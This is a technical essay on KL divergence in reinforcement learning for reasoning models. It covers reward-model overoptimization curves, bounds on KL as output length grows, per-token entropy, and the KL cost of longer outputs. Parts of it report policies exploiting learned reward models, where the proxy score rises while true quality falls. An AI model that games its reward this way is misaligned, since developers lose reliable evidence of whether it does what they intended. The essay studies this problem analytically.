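# Output length and the KL ceiling in reinforcement learning for reasoning

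## KL divergence, reasoning training and the overoptimization curve

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Reinforcement learning changes a language model by rewarding some of its outputs over others, and researchers use KL divergence to measure how far the changed model has moved from the original. They plot this distance against quality to find, and ideally predict, the point at which further training still raises the model's training score but makes it worse at what its developers wanted.

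The best-known overoptimization curve dates from 2022 and comes from models that gave short answers. Since then, developers have trained models to reason before they answer, often over thousands of words. KL adds up over everything a model writes, so a larger KL in a modern run could come from harder optimization or mostly from longer text.

### Policies and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one, appends it to the text and repeats until it samples a special token that ends the response. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy.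 The reference policy is the fixed model from which they measure change, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

Chain of thought is the working a model writes before its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning models, used a prompt template that puts the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. Reasoning tokens and answer tokens count equally toward the KL divergence, even though the tags separate them.

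For each question, the training software samples several responses, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring responses more probable. To train R1-Zero, a model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question. They judged each response by how many standard deviations its score was above or below the average for that question.

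A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes by checking the response. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version, in which a program extracts the final answer and awards 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the check can be a set of test cases. A learned reward model is a second neural network, trained on comparisons between pairs of responses to predict which one a judge would prefer. Developers use reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, which no program can check.

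Guo and colleagues kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training. For the same reason, they used preference-based rewards for the later R1 model only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement learning stage. The distinction between rule-based and learned rewards is not always clear, however. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) first used rules to match mathematical answers, then switched to a language model as judge when the answers could take too many valid forms for rules to handle.

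The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, and the gold reward is the score that stands for what people really want. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

### KL in nats, and the sum over tokens

Write p for the trained policy and q for the reference policy. For a given prompt,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over every possible response y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

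KL is large when the trained policy regularly gives responses that the reference policy would rarely have given. For example, a question might have only two possible responses, yes and no, each with a probability of one half under the reference policy. If training shifts this to 90% yes and 10% no, KL is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. If the trained policy always answers yes, KL is log 2, about 0.69 nats. If the reference policy had given yes a probability of only 1%, KL for a policy that always answers yes would be log 100, about 4.6 nats.

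KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping p and q in the 90/10 example changes it from 0.368 to 0.511 nats. Work on reinforcement learning puts the trained policy first, which makes KL an average over that policy's own outputs and therefore convenient to estimate. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert explains how to do this by sampling responses from the trained policy, computing each token's log-probability under both models, and summing the differences over the response. A single sample can give a negative value (a "no" in the example gives log(0.1/0.5), about −1.6), but the true average is never negative.

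Summing over the response is legitimate because of the chain rule for KL. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the log-ratio between the two policies splits into one piece per token. Average over responses from the trained policy and each piece becomes a small KL in its own right:

KL(p‖q) = the average, over responses drawn from p, of Σₜ KLₜ.

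Here KLₜ is the token KL at position t, which is the KL between the two next-token distributions given the prompt and the first t − 1 tokens of that response. The total is the sequence KL. The rule is exact, and it holds for responses of varying length because the decision to stop is also a token.

Suppose the model then makes a second yes-or-no choice. After a first "yes", the trained policy again moves from an even split to 90/10, and after a first "no" it agrees with the reference policy completely. The second token's KL is weighted by the trained policy's probabilities for the first token, so the sequence KL is 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.368 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.699 nats. Using the reference policy's even weights would give 0.552, which is not the KL between the two policies in either direction.

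Token KL is never negative, so each additional token in a response either increases the total or, where the two policies agree, leaves it unchanged. The largest total that any policy could reach rises roughly in proportion to the length allowed, but how much each token adds in practice has to be measured.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

Lambert describes KL as the "optimization distance spent", notes that it is not a true distance, and says that a very large KL during training usually means a bug or a broken model. The practice of using KL to measure the amount of optimization comes mainly from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They wanted to measure how the gold reward changes as a policy optimizes a proxy. Collecting enough human preference labels for this would have been too expensive, so they used a gold reward model in place of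 human judges.

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. The policies were GPT-3-series models, mostly of 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Because the gold score takes very little compute, they could track it through as much optimization as they liked. But the gold model is a neural network of the same family as the proxies, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not transfer to real human judgement.

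They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model's weights alone: draw n responses from the starting policy and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. For both methods they plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL from the starting policy, a choice of scale that they took from earlier work by Bai and colleagues. Two formulas fitted the results:

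- best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient α governs the early gains and β governs how quickly they turn into losses. Both values differ by method. When β is above zero, the curves for both methods rise to a peak and then fall. Larger proxy reward models had smaller β, so their curves peaked later. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to responses drifting away from the kind of text the proxy was trained on.

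For best-of-n nobody has to estimate KL from samples, because there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that have a lower proxy score than a given response. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. That density is also the ratio between the probability of a response under best-of-n and its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n's own outputs, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n if ties are rare enough to ignore. This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. The formula doesn't depend on response length, so picking the best of a thousand essays gives the same KL divergence as picking the best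 of a thousand one-line answers.

Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-n curve on new data. They chose its form using data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new scores well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning curve is weaker, because they chose its form after trying several, partly for how well each extrapolated. That curve also cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

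The curves do not justify using KL to compare methods. The 2022 paper is more careful about this than many later uses of it. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gains or losses, and Gao and colleagues concluded that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms." Their general reason was that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

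KL worked better as a measure of optimization within a single method, when the researchers changed only the size of the policy or the strength of the KL penalty. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made training converge sooner but did not change the gold reward at a given KL, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They did not vary response length.

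The responses were also short. The appendix prints the answers that best-of-n selected for one riddle, which asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer at n = 10 was "A sponge", and the longest answer shown has fewer than 50 words. One riddle can't establish how long the responses usually were, but the training prompts were everyday instructions and nothing suggests long chains of reasoning. The results are from 2022 and cover models and outputs of that period.

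### How long responses have become

R1-Zero is the standard example of response length growing during training. Guo and colleagues report that its average length on the training questions rose steadily throughout the run, and that the model came to write "hundreds to thousands of tokens" per problem. They capped responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 from then until training ended at step 10,400. Both length and accuracy jumped when the limit doubled. Over the full run, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

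In the fine-tuning data that the same team assembled for R1, most of the reasoning examples come from a model partway through R1's own training. The team removed the less readable ones, but the mathematics examples still average 6,094 tokens and the programming examples 7,436. General examples, such as writing and factual questions, average 1,420.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with a plain 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty. Reward and response length rose together in models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, although the largest model's response length fluctuated along the way.

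In a newer and much larger run, Tang and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model and raised the limit on its responses from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, doubling it every 800 steps. Average length climbed steadily through the first 2,800 steps and kept climbing after the team switched to new training data. After two further stages of reinforcement learning and a round of fine-tuning on deliberately shortened solutions, the finished model still averages 20,817 tokens per response in its most expansive mode. Its medium mode, trained under a limit of 16,000 tokens, averages 8,085, and its low mode, trained under a limit of 4,000, averages 2,353. The limit and the typical length evidently differ, and a calculation that uses one in place of the other will be off by a factor of about two in the medium and low modes.

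Tang and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears more directly on KL, using a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. Responses were nearly twice as long with a limit of 32,000 tokens as with a limit of 16,000, but the reward was only marginally higher. Unfortunately, they do not report how much KL the extra tokens added, though the comparison is close to the experiment one would want.

Output length often grows during reinforcement learning, but it can also fall. In *GlyphBench* (2026), which presents a set of training environments for language models, reinforcement learning cut the mean output on a reasoning test from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 under a limit of 32,000, while accuracy rose. The model's outputs were already long before training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median response length fell for two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters as they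 trained on verifiable rewards, and contrasts this with the growth in R1-Zero. Runs that do produce long outputs now reach responses of twenty thousand tokens, compared with answers of a few dozen words in 2022.

Suppose, for illustration, that a trained policy differs from its reference policy by an average of 0.01 nats per token. The total is half a nat over a 50-token answer, but 200 nats over 20,000 tokens, which is twenty times the KL of the most extreme best-of-n experiment that Gao and colleagues ran. Under the best-of-n formula, 200 nats corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 10⁸⁷ samples. Gao and colleagues advised against such comparisons across methods, and this one is hard to take literally as a measure of how hard the run optimized. The two policies do still differ by 200 nats, and some of that difference may be exactly what the reward selected for. Because KL is summed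 over tokens, it is unclear what a larger KL means when outputs also get much longer.

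## How the largest possible KL grows with output length

Whether a KL divergence of 200 nats over a 20,000-token response is large depends partly on the largest value possible. For any length limit, this maximum follows from the definition of KL. Only gibberish reaches it, so a lower, more realistic ceiling is also useful.

### The least likely response

The surprisal of a response is the logarithm of one over its probability. A response with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL gives

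KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log(1/q(y)) − Σ p(y) · log(1/p(y)).

The term before the minus sign is the average surprisal, under the reference policy, of the trained policy's responses. The term after it is the trained policy's entropy. The entropy is zero if the policy always gives the same response, and it grows as the policy spreads its probability over more responses. In the earlier 90/10 example, the average surprisal is 0.693 nats and the entropy is 0.325 nats, so the KL is 0.368 nats.

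Entropy is never negative, so KL is at most the average surprisal. That average can't exceed the surprisal of the reference policy's least likely response, so neither can KL. A policy that always gives that response has zero entropy, so its KL equals this limit, the KL ceiling.

To see how it depends on length, let ε be the smallest probability that the reference policy ever gives to a next token. A response of T tokens then has a probability of at least ε multiplied by itself T times, and under a limit of T tokens

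KL(p‖q) ≤ T · log(1/ε).

Doubling the length limit doubles the bound on KL. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the least likely token can't have a probability above 1 in 100,000. A policy that always chose the least likely token other than the one that ends the response would therefore add at least 11.5 nats of KL per token. If ε is 10⁻¹⁰, the bound is 23 nats per token, or 11,500 nats for 500 tokens and 230,000 nats for 10,000 tokens.

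The trained policy's average length gives a tighter bound than the limit T. The argument above also applies to a single token, so no token KL can exceed log(1/ε). Tang and Munos (2025) sum token KLs over responses of random length in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Doing the same here gives a sequence KL of at most log(1/ε) times the average length. If a policy can write up to 64,000 tokens but averages 20,000, this bound is less than a third of the one based on the limit.

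### One ordinary response

At every position, a policy at the absolute ceiling writes a token that is among the least likely under the reference policy. It is hard to think of a sensible reward that would favour this.

Suppose instead that we draw one response at random from the reference policy, and the trained policy then gives that response every time. The trained policy has collapsed completely, but onto ordinary text. Its entropy is zero, so its KL is the surprisal of that response under the reference policy. The average of this KL over possible draws is the typical-response ceiling, Σ q(y) · log(1/q(y)), which is the entropy of the reference policy's responses.

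Response entropy can also be calculated token by token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) state in *LLM Probability Concentration* that the entropy of the whole response is the expected sum of the token entropies, where a token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution after a particular prefix. The typical-response ceiling therefore rises with length at a rate equal to the average entropy per token. At 0.3 nats per token, which corresponds to choosing among about 1.35 equally likely tokens, the ceiling is 150 nats for a 500-token response and 3,000 nats for a 10,000-token response. The second figure is so large because a model could write a vast number of different 10,000-token responses, and a typical one has a probability of roughly 10⁻¹³⁰³ under the reference policy.

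For long responses, it matters less than one might expect which response is sampled. Yang and colleagues use a theorem showing that as a sampled response grows, its surprisal per token converges to the average of the token entropies along it. In samples from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap between the two shrank towards zero as outputs got longer. Two responses can still differ in total surprisal because one is longer or passes through more uncertain stretches.

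The reference policy's response entropy is a ceiling on KL for any policy whose responses have, on average, at least as high a log-probability under the reference policy as the reference policy's own responses. For such a policy, KL is at most the reference policy's response entropy minus the trained policy's, so a policy that keeps some randomness stays below the ceiling by at least its own entropy. A policy that writes more unusual text can exceed the ceiling.

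Raising the length limit raises the absolute ceiling even if the model doesn't change, but it raises the typical-response ceiling only if the reference policy writes longer responses. If the reference policy usually stops after 500 tokens and the trained policy writes 10,000, the 3,000 nats calculated above do not apply directly, because the trained policy's responses are no longer typical of the reference policy and the extra length itself adds to the KL.

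### The slope in reasoning models

The 0.3 was an illustration. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed published distribution of token entropies. It reports the entropy at more than a million tokens generated by Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, as it answered AIME questions at temperature 1, the sampling setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The average must therefore be more than 0.2 × 0.672, or 0.134 nats, but these two percentages don't determine how much more.

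So most tokens add almost nothing to the ceiling. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) also finds that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total, based on 45.9 million tokens from three models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The tokens that do contribute are mostly transitions. Wang and colleagues list words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" among those with the highest average entropy, while word endings and pieces of mathematical expressions have the lowest. A thousand tokens of routine algebra therefore raise the ceiling much less than a thousand tokens of reconsidering earlier steps.

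Yang and colleagues directly measured the average entropy per token for two Llama models trained on R1's outputs, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They report the exponential of this entropy, called the branching factor, which was 1.23 for both models on science and mathematics questions. That is 0.207 nats per token, averaged within each response and then across responses. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and discarded the least likely tokens, both of which lower entropy, so the slope should be steeper for the unmodified distributions.

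*Shorthand for Thought* (2026) implies a much higher average entropy for 22.9 million tokens generated by QwQ-32B, another Alibaba reasoning model. The paper's method merges common phrases into single units. Tokens outside those phrases make up 84.9% of the total and have an average entropy of 1.27 bits, or 0.88 nats. The average over all tokens would therefore be at least 0.747 nats, even if the tokens inside the phrases had zero entropy.

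| Where the slope comes from | Nats per token | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, minimum implied by Wang and colleagues | 0.134 | 67 | 1,340 | 2,690 |
| R1-trained Llama models, Yang and colleagues | 0.207 | 104 | 2,070 | 4,140 |
| Illustration | 0.300 | 150 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| QwQ-32B, minimum implied by *Shorthand for Thought* | 0.747 | 374 | 7,470 | 14,900 |

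The slopes differ by a factor of more than five, and it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the questions and sampling settings. The illustration is at least the right order of magnitude. To find the ceiling for a particular run, it is best to measure the entropy of that run's reference policy on its prompts.

The reference policy matters because training stages before reinforcement learning can change entropy a great deal. Yang and colleagues followed one publicly released series of models on a story-writing task at temperature 1. The branching factor fell from 4.05 (1.40 nats per token) for the base model to 2.35 (0.85 nats) after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and to 2.17 (0.77 nats) after reinforcement learning. A 1,000-token story therefore has a typical-response ceiling of about 1,400 nats from the base model and 850 from the fine-tuned one.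 These values shouldn't carry over to reasoning, because stories allow more varied continuations than mathematics does. But the ceiling may well rise faster with length for runs that start from a base model, as R1-Zero's did, than for the finished reasoning models in the table.

The KL ceiling depends on the prompts because they determine output length. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs averages 1,032 tokens on grade-school arithmetic and 14,485 on AIME 2025. If 0.207 nats per token held for both, the ceiling would be about 210 nats on the arithmetic and 3,000 on the competition problems. A KL averaged over a mixture of prompts can therefore change a lot when the mixture changes.

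### When entropy changes along the response

The typical-response ceiling is the sum of the expected token entropies, so each additional token raises it by that token's expected entropy. Multiplying the average entropy per token by the length gives the ceiling at other lengths only if that average stays the same.

Entropy usually falls as a response goes on. Yang and colleagues found this in most of their tasks, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When they replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens, entropy rose sharply, then fell again as the model continued. This suggests that models become more predictable largely because they condition on their own writing.

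If entropy per token falls as the response gets longer, the ceiling rises more slowly but does not necessarily stop rising. Suppose that entropy starts at 0.5 nats per token and decays towards 0.2, with the excess shrinking by a factor of e every 1,000 tokens. The ceiling is then about 218 nats at 500 tokens and 2,300 at 10,000, so a twentyfold increase in length raises it by a factor of 10.5. The excess adds at most 300 nats in total, so later growth is close to linear at 0.2 nats per token. The ceiling would level off only if entropy fell towards zero fast enough for its sum over all tokens to stay finite. This could happen in a response stuck repeating itself, but Jiang and colleagues say such loops were rare in their samples.

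When several responses to the same question are correct, the longer ones tend to have higher average entropy per token. Jiang and colleagues took groups of 16 responses and compared each longer correct one with the shortest correct one. The longer responses averaged 0.031 nats more per token on AIME 2024, 0.056 more on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions and 0.066 more on AIME 2025. Entropy can still fall within each response. A model tends to start another round of checking when it is uncertain, so responses with more uncertain moments tend to run longer. If a 4,000-token solution averages 0.20 nats per token and an 8,000-token solution averages 0.25, doubling the length multiplies the surprisal by 2.5, from about 800 nats to 2,000.

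The largest possible KL may also depend on whether the response is correct. *ERR+* (2026) plots the running average of entropy over responses to AIME 2024 questions and finds that it declines more sharply in correct responses than in incorrect ones. At equal length and equal starting entropy, a policy that collapsed onto a correct response would therefore have a lower KL than one that collapsed onto an incorrect response.

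*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real decisions or mere uncertainty. The KL ceiling is the same in either case because it depends only on the probabilities.

### Truncation, context limits and tool outputs

The derivation assumed that the reference policy gives every token at least some probability. This is true of a model's full output distribution, but samplers often remove unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the ones it keeps. Yang and colleagues mostly used p = 0.9, and Jiang and colleagues used 0.95. If the reference policy includes this step, ε is zero. The KL is then infinite if the trained policy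 gives any probability to a discarded token after a prefix it can reach, so the absolute ceiling is infinite for a response of any length. The typical-response ceiling still holds, because a response sampled from the truncated reference policy contains no discarded tokens.

Truncating only the trained policy keeps KL finite but can still distort it. For example, if the "trained" policy is just the untrained reference policy with top-p sampling, each token adds to the KL the logarithm of one over the probability the sampler kept. At p = 0.9 this is at most 0.105 nats per token, or 1,050 nats over 10,000 tokens. The actual KL would be much smaller, because at most positions in a reasoning response one token has nearly all the probability and the sampler discards almost nothing. Still, a KL figure for long outputs means little unless both policies use the same sampling settings or neither is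 truncated.

Lowering the reference policy's sampling temperature, for example from 1 to 0.6, raises the absolute ceiling because it makes rare tokens rarer, but lowers the typical-response ceiling because it concentrates probability on the likely tokens.

A context limit is the most text that a model can process at once, so T can be no larger than the space left after the prompt. Developers usually set a lower limit for training. Wang and colleagues allowed 20,000 tokens per response and later 29,000, which raises the absolute ceiling by 45%. Doubling R1-Zero's limit partway through training doubled its absolute ceiling from one step to the next. Cutting a response off at the limit adds no KL, because the software cuts both policies off at the same point. The unused positions after a response that ends early add none either. Yang and colleagues treat them as repeated end tokens with a probability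 of 1, so the two policies agree there.

In agent runs, only the tokens the model writes count toward the KL. An agent is a model that can use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, so its transcript mixes the model's text with text from the tools. The probability of a transcript is the product of the policy's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for the tool outputs. Given the same history, the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio between the two. In a 40,000-token transcript with 30,000 tokens of search results, only the other 10,000 count. At 0.3 nats per token, the typical-response ceiling is 3,000 nats, rather than the 12,000 that counting every token would give. Software that sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in the transcript doesn't calculate this KL, because it includes search results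 that neither policy generated.

Tool outputs can still affect the tokens that come after them. Yang and colleagues gave models a task and a partial plan, then a message from the environment. Entropy at the next step was higher when the message described an event that upset the plan, or was random noise, than when it described expected progress. The effect was weaker in models with heavier post-training. An agent that often gets surprising results could therefore have a steeper slope than the same model reasoning alone. The trained policy may also make different tool calls and so get different results. KL already accounts for this because it is averaged over the trained policy's own transcripts.

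### How far below the ceiling a policy can stay

The KL of best-of-n sampling stays below log n at any output length, so n would have to grow exponentially with length to keep up with the ceiling. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, consider a KL budget of δ nats for each of m tokens, which best-of-n matches at n = exp(mδ). With δ = 0.01, that is about 22,000 samples for 1,000 tokens and 10⁴³ for 10,000. They study a simplified setting where each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text and the reward is a sum of local rewards. In this setting, best-of-n with that many samples approaches the best policy that reinforcement learning could find within the budget, in that the KL per token between them goes to zero as m grows. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, had proved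 a similar result for independent tokens. Both results assume a KL budget proportional to length, and neither is evidence that a training run would use all of it.

Reinforcement learning can reach a much higher KL than best-of-n, but it doesn't have to, and some evidence suggests that it stops well short of collapsing onto a single response. Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on verifiable rewards for 1,360 steps, then looked at the 20% of positions in the trained model's responses with the highest entropy. Of those positions, 86.7% were also in the top 20% under the base model, and overall entropy patterns had changed only gradually during training. A collapsed policy would have zero entropy at every position. But similar entropy doesn't guarantee a small KL. If the base model chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40% and the trained model reverses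 them, entropy is unchanged but the token KL is 0.08 nats. A few thousand such reversals would add up to hundreds of nats.

The ceiling is also less useful for predicting the final KL when outputs are long. At 0.3 nats per token, a 50-token answer has a typical-response ceiling of 15 nats, and the 10 nats of the largest best-of-n experiment in 2022 would be two-thirds of that. At 20,000 tokens the ceiling is 6,000 nats, and the hypothetical run's 200 nats would be about 3% of it. The ceiling limits KL to a narrow range for answers of a few dozen words, but it leaves a range of thousands of nats for long chains of thought, where the final KL depends on the reward, the amount of training and any KL penalty.

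## What it costs in KL to write longer outputs

If a trained policy writes longer responses than its reference policy, some of the KL between them comes from the difference in length. This part can be small. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, a policy can go from 500 tokens to 5,000 with only 7 to 41 nats of KL, while the typical-response ceiling rises by more than 900 nats. But the extra tokens that add the least KL are often useless, so filling a long response with good reasoning may take more KL than making it long.

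### Splitting KL into length and content

Every response has a definite length, so the chain rule can split sequence KL into a length term and a content term:

KL(p‖q) = KL(p_L‖q_L) + the average, over lengths ℓ drawn from p_L, of KL(p(·|ℓ)‖q(·|ℓ)).

Here p_L and q_L are the two policies' distributions over lengths, and the second term compares the responses they give at the same length. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, use the same identity for agents. They group outputs that lead to the same action, and note that the second term is smallest when the policy keeps the reference policy's mix of outputs within each group.

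The same is true when responses are grouped by length. If a policy changes only how often each length occurs and keeps the reference policy's distribution of responses within each length, the content term is zero. The length term is therefore the minimum KL divergence for a given change in the length distribution.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives short responses 90% of the time and long ones 10% of the time, and training reverses these proportions. The length term is 0.9 · log 9 + 0.1 · log(1/9) = 1.76 nats. If the reference policy has a thousand equally likely long responses and the trained policy always gives the same one when it writes a long response, the content term adds 0.9 · log 1,000, or 6.2 nats.

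### From 500 tokens to 5,000

The simplest case is a reference policy with the same small chance of stopping at every token. If its mean length is m, this chance is 1/m. To multiply the mean length by k, the trained policy divides the chance by k. At each of the km tokens it writes on average, it is then slightly more likely than the reference policy to continue, which adds about 1/m − 1/(km) nats per token, or k − 1 in total. When it finally stops, it does something that the reference policy was k times more likely to do at that point, which subtracts log k. The cost is therefore about

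k − 1 − log k.

No other length distribution with the same mean has a lower KL divergence from this reference policy. The table compares this divergence with the rise in the typical-response ceiling at 0.207 nats of entropy per token, the average for the R1-trained Llama models. The comparison assumes that the reference policy's long responses have the same entropy per token as its short ones.

| Change in mean length | Least cost (nats) | Rise in ceiling (nats) |
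|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 | 0.3 | 104 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 6.7 | 932 |
| 500 to 20,000 | 35.3 | 4,040 |

Real models don't stop at a constant rate, and long responses may be much rarer than this example assumes. Suppose the reference policy exceeds 5,000 tokens once in a million responses. A policy that always exceeds 5,000 tokens then has a KL of at least log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Drawing responses from the reference policy until one is long enough gives exactly this KL. A policy that exceeds 5,000 tokens only half the time needs at least 6.2 nats.

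The third example is the end-of-sequence token, which ends a response. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines its probability after a given prefix as the probability that a response beginning with that prefix ends there. This should be close to zero in the middle of a calculation and much higher after a final answer. If the reference policy would stop with probability 0.99 after its answer, a policy that always continues has a token KL of log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, there. If each continuation runs for 500 tokens before the reference policy would again stop with probability 0.99, going from 500 tokens to 5,000 takes nine continuations and adds 41 nats of KL.

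That is three times the KL of the one-in-a-million case, but still less than 5% of the rise in the ceiling. Overriding the stop is an inefficient way to lengthen responses, because the policy reaches its first answer as quickly as before and then has to continue past it. Reweighting by length also favours responses that took a long time to reach an answer.

The reference policy's entropy also splits into a length part and a content part. A limit of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000 possible lengths, so the length part is at most log 32,000, or 10.4 nats. The typical-response ceiling is in the thousands of nats, so nearly all of the KL it allows is for changes in content.

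### How real models stop

The constant-stopping formula probably underestimates the KL needed to lengthen outputs. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, averages 27,320 tokens on AIME questions under a limit of 64,000. If the model had a constant chance of stopping at each token and the same mean length, it would finish about 14% of its responses within 4,000 tokens and 25% within 8,000. In the paper's evaluation, it finished none within 4,000 and 5% within 8,000. Its response lengths therefore vary less than the formula assumes, and they presumably vary even less for any single question.

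Lengthening outputs takes more KL when their lengths are narrowly spread. If lengths follow a gamma distribution whose standard deviation is c times its mean, multiplying the mean length by k takes (k − 1 − log k)/c² nats. A constant chance of stopping corresponds to c = 1. A tenfold increase takes 27 nats when c = 0.5. When c = 0.1 it takes 670, which is no longer small compared with the ceiling, and continuing past the answer would then take less KL.

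The KL added by continuing depends on the end-of-sequence probability, which has rarely been measured. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful measurements. It studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the responses and a teacher model's probabilities provide the training signal. Early in training, the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, gave its usual end-of-sequence token a probability of about 0.8 at the end of its responses. At exactly 0.8, continuing adds log(1/0.2), or about 1.6 nats. The average would be higher, because the probability varies between responses and the KL added rises steeply as the probability approaches 1.

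KL can be large for a trivial reason. In the same measurements, the teacher ended its responses with a different token from the student's, and the student gave that token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹. A policy that always used the teacher's token would have a KL of about 25 nats from the student, even if every visible word were the same. That is almost four times the KL from the tenfold lengthening in the table.

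Models that already reason at length often keep writing after they have found the answer. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, tested three such models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found substantial unnecessary steps in over half of the samples. In one response, the model reached the correct answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. They also found that the token that ends the reasoning can have a fairly low probability even when stopping there would give a short, correct solution. If that probability were 0.3, always continuing at that point would add only 0.36 nats of KL. Earlier training can also change this amount. In *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of clinical dialogue, models trained on preferences assigned a lower probability to the end-of-sequence token after the reference answer than models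 fine-tuned on demonstrations did.

No one seems to have published the KL between length distributions for a reinforcement learning run, but one comparison gives a lower bound. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B finished 98% of its responses within 2,000 tokens, while Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which was trained from it with reinforcement learning, finished 65%. If we count only whether a response finishes within that limit, the KL is 0.35 · log(0.35/0.02) + 0.65 · log(0.65/0.98), or about 0.7 nats. The KL between the full distributions of length could be several times larger.

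Some runs lengthen outputs little or not at all. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compared 256 responses per question before and after training for two small Qwen models and found no substantial change in average length. Zavidnyi and colleagues' runs shortened outputs. After training under a limit of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 4,970 tokens on AIME, less than a fifth of its original length.

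### What the extra tokens contain

A policy that only reweights by length inherits the content of the reference policy's long responses, much of which may be repetition. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses to AIME questions, compared with 4% for the larger model whose outputs it had learned from.

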